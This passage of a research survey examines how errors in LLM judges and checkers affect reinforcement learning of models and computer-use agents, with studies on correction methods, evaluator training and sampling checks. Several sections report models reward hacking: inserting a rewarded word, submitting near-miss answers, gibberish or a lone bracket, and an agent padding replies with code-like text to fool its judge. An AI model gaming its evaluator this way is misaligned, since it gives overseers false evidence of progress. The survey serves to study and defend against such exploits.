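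Judges that agreed more closely with the references didn't always produce better models. On a mixed set of medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.46 after training with Grok 4.20 as its judge and 0.37 with GPT oss 20B, although GPT oss 20B agreed more closely with the references. With the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B as its judge, the model scored 0.45.

Averaged over all the tasks, models trained with Gemma 4 26B finished 1 point behind those trained with the best judge, and grading cost 98.8% less than it would have with the reference models. But the researchers picked Gemma 4 26B partly because of its training results, so a team choosing a judge in advance should expect a larger gap. Picking the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy gave an average gap of 2.7 points. On the mixed medical questions, this rule gave a gap of 6.2 points, and the model got less than half of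 the available improvement.

Group-relative training helps explain why agreement is a poor guide. If a judge wrongly rejects the same criterion in all eight answers, its agreement falls but the ranking of the answers stays the same. A single mistake on a heavily weighted criterion may reverse the ranking while barely changing agreement.

Training with LFM2 24B as the judge left the smallest model well below its untrained score. LFM2 24B's agreement score (F1) on hard medical questions was only 0.54. Qwen3 8B also ended up worse than before training when it judged its own answers, even though its agreement score on those questions was about 0.76, the same as Gemma 4 26B's. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues don't explain this failure, but a model that rewards its own answers may be more likely to reinforce mistakes it can't recognise.

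The reference models are also imperfect. Two human experts checked 50 of Claude's medical verdicts and found no errors, but all three reference models could share a bias with the training judges. A model that learned to satisfy that bias would look better than it was.

### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Egashira and colleagues built specific weaknesses into an otherwise perfect evaluator and used it to train models on decimal arithmetic. Before training, Qwen3 1.7B solved about 21% of problems and OLMo3 7B about 16%. The table shows their accuracy after training.

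| Evaluator's errors | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a certain harmless word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a certain harmful word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

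The random errors did fairly little damage. Rejecting a common format also did fairly little, because the models learned to use another one. Even an evaluator that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, because Qwen3 switched to Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

The exploitable errors did far more damage. When the evaluator accepted approximate answers, the models quickly learned to give answers just close enough to pass. Almost every attempt then earned the full reward, which left no differences in reward within a group to learn from, and the models stopped improving.

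The two words had very different effects because of what usually came with them. The harmless word tended to appear alongside sound working, so the models learned to include it and still solved many problems. The harmful word tended to appear when a model wrote a program in its answer, which it couldn't run, so it made up the result. Training rewarded this habit until the models had almost stopped solving problems properly.

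Egashira and colleagues calculate the average advantage that answers with a given feature would receive from a perfect evaluator. A negative value means these answers are worse than the model's others. Common features led to collapse when this value was negative and usually to a plateau when it was positive. Rare features with a negative value tended to disappear before the model could exploit them.

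This collapse is a serious problem for any rule based only on J. The evaluator that rewarded the harmful word accepted every right answer, so its J was 1 minus the false-positive rate and could not fall below 0. The theory of random errors therefore predicts slower learning, or at worst no learning. That prediction fails here because the theory assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted. An answer with the rewarded word always earned 1, while an answer without it earned 1 only if it was right. Early in training, when the models were usually wrong, including the word earned much more reward than trying to solve the problem.

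The evaluator's initial error rate was also a poor predictor of harm to training. In another test, the evaluator accepted approximate answers only on one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers that earned a reward but made the results worse, especially for OLMo3. The change probably taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

These errors are artificial and very easy to trigger. When the rewarded word earned a reward only half the time, the models no longer exploited it. The effect also depends on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never produced the harmful word during training, so it learned almost as well as with a perfect evaluator.

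### An agent that fooled its evaluator

A similar failure occurred in an agent that used simulated phone apps. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark whose evaluator compares the agent's actions with a reference list. Fixed rules check details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent answered, and a language-model judge checks free text, such as a message's content.

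When the team used an early version of this evaluator for reinforcement learning, the agent learned to exploit the judge on search tasks, where the evaluator checks only one action, the final reply to the user. The agent began to fill its replies with increasingly complicated text that looked like code, and the judge accepted them even though they didn't answer the question. The team stopped the exploit by adding a general check on the style of replies.

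The evaluator is very accurate on ordinary runs. On 450 hand-labelled runs, its verdicts matched the human labels 98% of the time and had a precision of 99%, compared with 72% and 53% for a language-model judge alone. Those figures imply a J of about 0.95 for the full evaluator and 0.5 for the judge alone. But a test on existing runs can't reveal an exploit that no agent has produced yet. Froger and colleagues describe the failure only briefly and don't give the agent's true success rate during it, so it is unclear how much performance suffered.

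Such a weakness may not take long to find. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) put realistic bugs into simple evaluators and had a search program look for high rewards. With one buggy mathematics checker, the program earned an average reward of 0.97 while only 15% of its answers were right. The program chose from a small set of ready-made answers that included exploits, which is a much easier task than a language model faces. But teams can use the same method to find some bugs with little effort before they start training.

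### Why do the studies disagree?

Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of these results by separating errors by whether the model can learn to cause them. Random errors mainly slow learning. Exploitable false positives can stop or reverse it. Systematic errors that the model can't exploit tend to lower accuracy gradually or have little effect.

The tests in MBPP are an example of the last kind. They are incomplete and accept some wrong programs, so even the clean training in the experiments by Plesner and colleagues included some wrong verdicts. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that these natural errors raised the reward during training by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. The false positives didn't become more common over 800 steps, and the model didn't learn a general way to exploit the gaps in the tests.

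Mistakes that the evaluator and the model share are more harmful than random ones. Zhu and Kang, whose 2026 study is part of the survey, replaced correct reference answers in mathematics with wrong answers that the model itself had given. Average accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with clean training when 10% of the references were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. (The true damage from wrong references could be larger, because about 16% of the supposedly wrong answers turned out to be right.)

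The purchase-date task shows why it matters when the judge and the agent make the same mistake. Suppose the judge misreads the Recent Orders table in the same way as the agent, so it always accepts the date from that table, but it accepts the right date only 80% of the time. If every failed attempt gives the Recent Orders date, J on this task is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. Training would make the wrong answer more common on this task, even if the judge's J over all tasks were 0.6. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so good verdicts on other tasks don't directly correct this error, though what the agent learns from them may carry over.

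The model being trained also affects the outcome. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the evaluator reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although J was 0.4. The theory predicts slower learning in both cases, so it doesn't explain why Llama was so much more sensitive to reversed rewards.

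### How far do these findings apply?

The studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed rely mostly on mathematics and cover a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and the models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. Several of the main results come from a single run or a single pair of model and judge.

Experiments rely heavily on Qwen models, which could make training look more tolerant of wrong verdicts than it is. When Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of 0, so the model shouldn't have learned anything from them. Llama models given random rewards improved little or got worse.

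One explanation is that training encouraged a style of reasoning that the Qwen model already had. Another is that the model had seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. Researchers still disagree about the cause. In either case, a rise in a Qwen model's score is weak evidence that it learned from the rewards.

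Training studies on agents' long tasks are still scarce, even with the Gaia2 experience and newer experiments that train computer-use agents with different evaluators. Agents have more ways to influence what a judge sees, because they choose which pages to open, what to change and how to describe their work. That gives them more potential exploits, but finding one may take longer when each run contains dozens of actions.

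### Why do error rates change during training?

An evaluator's false-positive rate is an average over different kinds of failed run, and training changes the mix. Suppose 95% of failed runs are ordinary and the evaluator accepts 10% of them. The other 5% contain an exploit, and it accepts them all. The overall false-positive rate is

0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 14.5%

If training raises the exploit's share of failures to half, the false-positive rate becomes 55%, although the evaluator hasn't changed. With t = 0.8, J falls from about 0.66 to 0.25. In the arithmetic experiments, the false-positive rate reached almost 100% within about 50 steps when the evaluator accepted approximate answers.

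An evaluator's error rates can also change without the model exploiting it. A more capable model makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its remaining failures may be more convincing. Zhou, Xu and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, tested a judge that had no reference answers. Its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models writing the answers got stronger. It also rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest questions but 0.6% of right answers to the easiest, so its false-negative rate would also rise if training moved on to harder tasks.

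False negatives can also become rarer, as they did when the arithmetic models stopped using a format that the evaluator rejected. But an improving agent produces cleaner data only if the false-positive rate stays reasonably low.

Few studies have directly measured this drift with ordinary judges. Mahmoud and colleagues studied medical answers and found that a weak judge was wrong about 39% of the criteria it newly credited at first and 65% later in training. A strong judge showed no such trend. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. A team that checks only the reward could mistake a growing false-positive rate for progress.

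### When does correcting for known error rates work?

If the error rates are known, it is possible to compensate for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe two ways to do this. The first, called backward correction, replaces the verdict v (1 for accept, 0 for reject) with

corrected reward = (v − f) / J

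With t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, an accepted attempt gets 1.33 and a rejected one gets −0.33. A right attempt then earns an average of 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33, or 1, and a wrong attempt earns an average of 0, the same rewards a perfect evaluator would give. But if J is small, dividing by it produces very large rewards and makes training unstable. With t = 0.55 and f = 0.45, for example, the rewards would be 5.5 and −4.5.

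The second method, forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate, n. It gives accepted attempts a weight of n and rejected attempts a weight of n − 1, so with n = 0.2 the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is then 0 for right attempts and −J for wrong ones. Training therefore makes wrong attempts less likely, which also makes right ones more likely.

Applying backward correction before GRPO normalizes the rewards has no effect on training. The correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO undoes both changes when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections after normalization.

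They also estimate the false-negative rate during training. A simple rule checks each mathematics answer, and a small language model re-examines a random sample of the answers that the rule rejected. They use the number of reversed verdicts to estimate how many right answers the rule missed. This method assumes that nearly every answer the rule accepts is right, which is reasonable for many mathematics checkers but not for a lenient judge of agent runs.

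The gains from correction depend on how well the errors fit its assumptions. Gupta and Joshi report that forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the researchers introduced false negatives for certain answer formats. With real rule-based checkers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, where the wrong verdicts came from the model's own mistakes, the correction failed even when it used the true error rates.

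There is no evidence that either correction works against exploitable errors, and there is good reason to doubt it. Both treat all accepted runs alike, so a run that exploits an evaluator error gets the same credit as one that solves the task. Knowing that the evaluator accepts 15% of failed runs doesn't help training if the correction can't identify which accepted runs failed.

Better verdicts on some of the runs can help more. Egashira and colleagues alternated their flawed evaluator with a perfect one. Using the perfect evaluator on one step in ten mostly prevented the plateaus, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent collapse. Even then, the models usually kept producing the features that the flawed evaluator rewarded, though they also learned to solve the problems.

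Another approach is to train judges on known exploits. In a study by Li, Wu and Liu that Gupta and Joshi describe, this training reduced the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judges. But when the researchers searched again, they found new exploits that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time.

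## Does a better evaluator produce a better agent?

A better evaluator usually produces a better agent, but the agent often gains less than one would expect from the evaluator's test scores. The cleanest test is to train copies of the same agent and change only the evaluator. Few teams have done this, and some of the most relevant results come from a single training run per evaluator. Even so, evaluators with almost equal test scores have led to very different results, including one training run that collapsed.

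### How VeriCUA looks for evidence

*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part checker for computer-use agents. It is separate from Sun and colleagues' checker of the same name. When the agent stops, a judge reads its actions and latest screenshots, writes a few checks for the task, and marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved. The judge accepts the run if every check is satisfied and rejects it if any is violated. Otherwise it sends the unresolved checks to a second model, the probe, which inspects the live application and reports what it finds. The judge can request two rounds of inspection, each with up to 15 actions.

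The judge therefore has to decide what to check and when to stop. One task required notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, requested a slide-by-slide comparison, and the probe kept scrolling without reaching an answer. The trained judge had the probe look for a slide without notes, since finding one was enough to reject the run. Another task was to turn off a feature called Presenter Console. The probe searched for nine steps and never found the setting when a check gave only its name, but needed two steps when the trained judge's check also gave the menu.

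The researchers first trained the judge to imitate about 1,270 evaluations by Kimi K2.6 whose verdicts matched executable tests. They then used reinforcement learning with these rewards:

| Final verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

If the judge has a probability q of being right without the probe, an immediate verdict earns q − 0.7(1 − q), or 1.7q − 0.7, on average. If the probe would settle the question for certain, using it earns 0.7. The judge therefore does better by probing whenever q is below about 82%.

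GRPO would need several evaluations of the same finished run. But inspecting an application can change it, and replaying the agent's actions may not reproduce the same final state, so the researchers evaluated each run once and compared rewards across different runs.

The table shows how often each judge agreed with executable tests. All of them could use a probe.

| Judge | Desktop (OSWorld) | Phone (MobileWorld) | Web (WebArena-Verified) | Average |
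|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| Kimi K2.6, prompted | 75.9% | 74.0% | 59.0% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, prompted | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, trained | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| MiniCPM-V 1B, prompted | 52.3% | 58.8% | 40.5% | 50.5% |
| MiniCPM-V 1B, trained | 77.1% | 75.5% | 62.3% | 71.6% |

Wang, Lu and colleagues conclude that the strategy for gathering evidence matters more than model size. The averages support this, but GPT-5.4 nearly tied with the trained 4B judge on desktop tasks and fell behind mainly on phones. The judges trained only on desktop tasks, so their improvement on phones suggests that the strategy transfers. On web tasks, the trained 4B judge was barely ahead of its untrained version, and both were wrong on more than a third of runs.

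### What the agent gained from VeriCUA

Wang, Lu and colleagues then used different judges to train the same agent, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, on 206 single-application desktop tasks. They tested it on those tasks and on 74 others that required several applications. The score was Pass@4, the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in four attempts. The bracketed numbers of solved tasks are calculated from the percentages.

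| Source of rewards | All 280 tasks | Single-application | Multi-application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting agent) | 43.9% (123) | 53.4% (110) | 17.6% (13) |
| ZeroGUI, screenshots only | 45.4% (127) | 54.4% (112) | 20.3% (15) |
| VeriCUA, prompted judge | 45.7% (128) | 54.9% (113) | 20.3% (15) |
| VeriCUA, trained judge | 47.1% (132) | 55.8% (115) | 23.0% (17) |

The paper's headline gains over the starting agent are 3.21 points overall and 5.40 points on multi-application tasks. These include whatever the agent would have gained from training with a worse judge. Compared with an agent trained using the prompted version of the same judge, the gains are 1.43 points overall, or four tasks, and 2.70 points on multi-application tasks, or two tasks. The researchers describe one agent-training run per judge and give no results for other random seeds.

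Differences this small could easily be chance. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, trained a 35-billion-parameter computer-use agent to correct specific mistakes and repeated the training with five random seeds. When the correction was to click a filter on a job site, the five agents made the right click in 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the test cases. Sahu and Pandey estimate that, in a setting as variable as theirs, a single-run improvement of the size usually published would have the wrong sign about a third of the time. Training an agent on many tasks may give steadier results than correcting one mistake, but a difference of four tasks between two runs is still weak evidence.

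The evidence that the trained judge gave more accurate rewards is stronger, because it comes from many verdicts. During the agent's training, the trained judge agreed with the tests 81.4% of the time, and the prompted judge agreed 77.8% of the time. Their false-negative rates were 4.6% and 10.0%.

Wang, Lu and colleagues don't report false-positive rates for these runs, but their other figures constrain them. If 40% of the agent's runs succeeded, each judge must have accepted roughly 27% to 30% of the failed ones. Training the judge would then have raised J only from a little over 0.6 to a little under 0.7, mostly by helping it recognise successes. One would expect a change that small to give the agent a modest gain. The trained judge also requested an inspection in only 4.3% of its decisions during the agent's training, so live evidence can have affected only a small share of the rewards.

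### The same phone agents with different judges

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with phone agents in *OS-Themis*. Their evaluator, also called OS-Themis, picks out the important steps of a run and checks each one using the screenshots before and after it. A reviewer model then looks for requirements that the checks missed, and a judge gives the verdict. The researchers compared it with ZeroGUI, which they gave only the last two screenshots, and with SEAgent, a model trained to evaluate runs.

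They tested each evaluator on 1,409 existing runs across five platforms, then used it to train two agents on 96 phone tasks. The false-positive rates and J values below are calculated from the scores they report for the 188 phone runs. The last two columns show the agents' success rates on AndroidWorld.

| Evaluator | Accuracy, all platforms | False positives, phone | J, phone | 4B agent | 8B agent |
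|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no training) | | | | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| SEAgent | 61.8% | 3% | 0.15 | 47.8% | 50.0% |
| ZeroGUI, 235B model | 79.6% | 26% | 0.64 | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| OS-Themis, 8B model | 79.3% | 7% | 0.72 | 50.9% | 53.4% |
| OS-Themis, 235B model | 88.0% | 11% | 0.84 | 51.3% | 54.7% |

ZeroGUI and the smaller version of OS-Themis had nearly the same average accuracy across all platforms, but the 4B agents they trained finished 4.8 points apart. This may be because ZeroGUI accepted about a quarter of the failed phone runs, while OS-Themis accepted about one in fifteen. The average didn't show this difference because ZeroGUI did relatively better on other platforms, which didn't matter for training a phone agent.

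Switching OS-Themis to the 235B model raised its accuracy by almost 9 points but improved the agents by only 0.4 and 1.3 points. For the 8B agent, ranking the four evaluators by J on phone runs gives the same order as ranking them by the performance of the agents trained with them. For the 4B agent, SEAgent doesn't fit this pattern, because it accepted only 18% of successful phone runs in the test but its agent did better than ZeroGUI's. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks, so that lead is two tasks, and the 4.8-point gap is only five or six. Each result again appears to come from a single training run.

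Training on more tasks helped more than using a larger judge. With 1,024 training tasks, the 4B agent reached 55.6%, compared with 51.3% after training on 96 tasks with the same evaluator. The longer run also used a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so the number of tasks may not explain the whole difference. A team that already has a reasonable evaluator may therefore do better to spend its money on more tasks.

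Li and colleagues also tested filtered training by collecting 15,110 phone runs and fine-tuning both agents on those that each evaluator accepted. The runs that OS-Themis accepted raised the agents' success rates by 6.9 and 5.0 points, more than those accepted by ZeroGUI or DigiRL, another evaluator. Training on every run made the agents worse, whereas unfiltered data still helped in Pan and colleagues' earlier experiments.

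OS-Themis used an average of 165,000 input tokens and 118 seconds to evaluate each run. The time matters less than it seems, because the agents took about 57 minutes to produce each batch of runs, and OS-Themis could start evaluating finished runs while the agents were still producing others.

### Equal at choosing, unequal at training

Some evaluators return a score instead of a verdict. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained models to read the record of a software repair and estimate the probability that the repair worked, without running the code. Researchers often test such an evaluator by having it choose the best of several runs. Two early versions did almost equally well on this test, raising the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. In reinforcement learning, however, one produced steady improvement and the other caused training to collapse.

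The test did not detect the difference because choosing the best run depends only on which run gets the highest score, whereas reinforcement learning uses all the scores. A better measure for training is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The evaluator that produced steady improvement had an AUC 0.095 higher than the other's. It was also about three times better calibrated, meaning its scores were closer to actual success rates.

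This one pair of evaluators differed in both respects, so it can't show which difference caused the collapse. The ranking of runs may well matter more than calibration, because an error that raises every run's score by the same amount makes the scores badly calibrated but doesn't affect group-relative training.

A poorly calibrated evaluator also hurt the agent outside the main benchmark. After training with one, the agent solved 15.0% of the tasks in Terminal Bench, which tests command-line work, compared with 30.0% after training with unit tests and 31.3% after training with scores from SWE-RM, the researchers' final evaluator.

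### Is accuracy on a fixed test a good predictor?

In mathematics, a more accurate evaluator has produced a worse model. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based checker and a small language model that re-examined the answers the rules rejected. Fine-tuning the small model raised its precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But Qwen averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks after training with the original small model and 55.6% after training with the fine-tuned one. With rules alone, it averaged 55.0%.

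Qwen learned to exploit the fine-tuned checker by submitting a single bracket or a string of gibberish, which the checker accepted. After about 450 training iterations, Qwen's rewards suddenly rose while its real performance fell. The 55.6% comes from the best point in training, before this drop.

*PRIME* (2026) provides evidence to the contrary. This benchmark tests evaluators on the reasoning behind answers in mathematics and engineering. The evaluators' accuracy on it explained 94% of the variation in the performance of 8-billion-parameter models trained with them, and 92% for 14-billion-parameter models.

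These results are compatible if accuracy predicts agent quality well only when evaluators differ a lot in accuracy. An evaluator that is right 90% of the time will usually train a better agent than one that is right 60% of the time. If two evaluators are right 79% and 80% of the time, the kinds of errors they make and the tasks on which they make them matter more than the difference in accuracy. A few exploitable errors can also outweigh a large advantage in accuracy.

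Evidence on this question is still thin because most papers report either how well an evaluator agrees with the truth or how much improvement it produces, but not both. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of evaluators for robots, found that researchers rarely report both. It also notes that the two measures diverge most when the evaluator supplies rewards for training.

A more useful test would take runs from the agent about to be trained, on the tasks it will practise, report both error rates, and include deliberate attempts to fool the evaluator. Huang and colleagues tried answers that began with a misleading claim to be correct. These fooled the small model 22% of the time before fine-tuning and 35% afterwards, which would have been a useful warning. But the original model also accepted meaningless symbols 24% of the time, and Qwen never exploited this during training, so such tests can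 reveal a weakness but not whether a particular agent will exploit it.

### Gathering more evidence

Inspecting the live application corrects errors that come from missing evidence. *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone agent that had to take two photos. The screenshots didn't show whether it had saved them, so the evaluator sent a second agent to look in the gallery. Checking a result is usually easier than producing it. On AndroidWorld, the same agent succeeded on 66.7% of inspection tasks, with an average of 6.2 steps, and 53.6% of the original tasks, with an average of 14.7 steps.

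Dai and colleagues added the parts of their evaluator one at a time. The error rates here follow from the results they report.

| Evaluator | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 88.8% | 16% | 7% |
| Inspection with a generic instruction | 89.5% | 6% | 15% |
| Full system | 94.8% | 5% | 5% |

A generic instruction to look for evidence hardly improved accuracy, because the evaluator accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes. The evaluator became much more accurate once a model planned each inspection and compared the findings with the agent's account. This fits the VeriCUA results, where the trained judge was mainly good at identifying what to look for.

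The full system cost about $0.06 per task. Dai and colleagues left training to future work, but they used the evaluator to decide when an agent should retry. This raised one agent's success rate from 56.5% to 67.2%, about 4 points more than with other evaluators.

Inspection can also make an evaluator worse. When a weaker 4-billion-parameter model carried out the inspections, accuracy was 85.7%, lower than with no inspection. VeriCUA performed no worse when Wang, Lu and colleagues replaced its 35-billion-parameter probe with a 4-billion-parameter one, but both probes were specialised in operating computers.

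### Training on executable outcomes

Training an evaluator on the results of executable tests can correct mistakes it makes even when it has the evidence. On desktop tasks, imitating correct evaluations raised the VeriCUA judge's agreement from 73.7% to 79.4%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 82.0%.

Training a good evaluator can require a lot of labelled runs. Shum and colleagues' evaluator had a calibration error of 0.48 after training on 500 runs, so its scores were off by almost half the scale on average. With 100,000 runs, the error was about a seventh as large. The evaluator must also be able to read a whole run. It could score only 12.5% of software runs with a limit of 32,000 tokens, but 99.5% with a limit of 128,000.

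An evaluator trained this way will also learn any mistakes in the tests, and as Huang and colleagues found, it may become easier to exploit. Its output format seems to affect this. They tested another trained checker, xVerify, which gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. The same kinds of trick fooled it about 1% of the time or less, and when they used it for training, its rewards stayed close to a reference judge's throughout. They suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chances to influence the verdict.

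### Combining evaluators

Combining evaluators works best when they make different mistakes. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the rules were almost always right when they accepted an answer, but they rejected many correct answers in unusual formats. Having the small model recheck only the rejected answers corrected some of these errors while keeping the reliable acceptances. This raised Qwen's score by 2.3 points over rules alone but made training take 25.7% longer.

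Shum and colleagues trained an agent using both unit tests and their evaluator's score, which lies between 0 and 1. A repair that passed the tests earned 1 plus its score, and a finished repair that failed them earned only its score. The score therefore affected the ranking among passing repairs and among failing ones, but never put a failing repair above a passing one. The agent solved 54.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified after this training and 51.8% after training with tests alone.

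Another option is to accept a run only if two evaluators accept it. Suppose each accepts 80% of good runs and 20% of bad ones, and their errors are independent. Together they accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of good runs and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of bad ones. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time, precision rises from 63% to 87%, while J stays at 0.6. If both evaluators always make the same mistakes, the second one adds nothing.

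Li and colleagues' voting experiments with OS-Themis suggest that separate votes often repeat the same errors. As they required more votes to agree, OS-Themis's precision rose and then levelled off, while it continued to reject more good runs. The remaining false positives were probably runs that it would have wrongly accepted however many times it voted.

### When is a stricter evaluator better?

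An evaluator that gives scores can also become stricter by accepting only high-confidence runs. This usually reduces both the share of good runs it accepts (t) and the share of bad runs it accepts (f). Suppose a stricter threshold lowers t from 0.8 to 0.5 and f from 0.2 to 0.05, and the agent succeeds on 30 of 100 runs.

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Good runs accepted | 24 | 15 |
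| Bad runs accepted | 14 | 3.5 |
| All runs accepted | 38 | 18.5 |
| Precision | 63% | 81% |
| Rejected runs that were good | 6 of 62 (10%) | 15 of 81.5 (18%) |
| J | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Li and colleagues derive a simple rule for such changes. Precision rises if

t × (fall in f) > f × (fall in t)

Here the left side is 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 and the right side is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so precision rises. J rises only if f falls by more than t does, which isn't the case here.

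The stricter threshold suits filtered training and memories that store only successes, provided that extra runs are easy to collect. A team would need about 6,700 runs instead of 4,200 to collect 1,000 good examples, but it would collect about 230 bad examples along with them instead of 580. The stricter threshold suits a memory like ReasoningBank less well, because ReasoningBank also stores lessons from rejected runs. Almost one in five of the runs it treats as failures would actually be successes, up from one in ten.

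Whether the stricter threshold helps with retries depends on how many attempts the agent gets. After three attempts, the formula for independent retries gives a final success rate of 47% with the stricter threshold and 50% with the original one. The two rates are practically equal after five attempts, and after ten they are 73% with the stricter threshold and 63% with the original.

Reinforcement learning gains little from this change if the errors are random. J falls by a quarter, but the rewards also vary less, so in a large group the gap between the advantages of right and wrong attempts shrinks by only about 6%. With groups of eight, however, the stricter evaluator rejects all eight attempts in 19% of cases, compared with 2% for the original, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Strictness may still be worthwhile if it removes false positives that the agent could exploit, but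 it won't help against an exploit that gets a high score.

Some changes give a better trade-off than this example. Adding the reviewer to OS-Themis lowered its recall from 88.4% to 82.3% but raised its precision from 85.7% to 92.8%. Its false-positive rate fell from about 15% to 6%, and J rose slightly. A threshold also works only if the scores separate good runs from bad ones. With Shum and colleagues' worse evaluator, the scores of good and bad runs overlapped so much that no threshold would have worked well.

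### Checking the agent's current runs

Executable tests and human labels are often too expensive to use on every run, but a team can use them on a sample during training. This catches errors that become common only after the agent changes. At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues generated answers to 1,000 training questions and compared the evaluator's rewards with GPT-4o's. They found the exploit because the two sets of rewards diverged after about 450 iterations. A test before training or a short trial run would probably have missed it.

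A small sample can be enough to find an exploit. If the exploit accounts for 5% of accepted runs, a random sample of 60 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one example. Measuring precision takes more labels. If 80 of 100 sampled runs are real successes, the true precision could plausibly be from about 71% to 87%. The team should also sample rejected runs, or it won't notice when the evaluator starts to reject good ones.

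The new labels can also keep the evaluator up to date. Gupta and Joshi cite an evaluator of reasoning steps that was fixed before reinforcement learning began and became less accurate as training went on. *RLAnything* (2026) describes a system that trains the evaluator along with the agent. In one test with an agent that operates a graphical interface, joint training raised the evaluator's accuracy on individual steps from 86.0% to 88.7%, and adapting the training tasks as well raised it to 91.3%.
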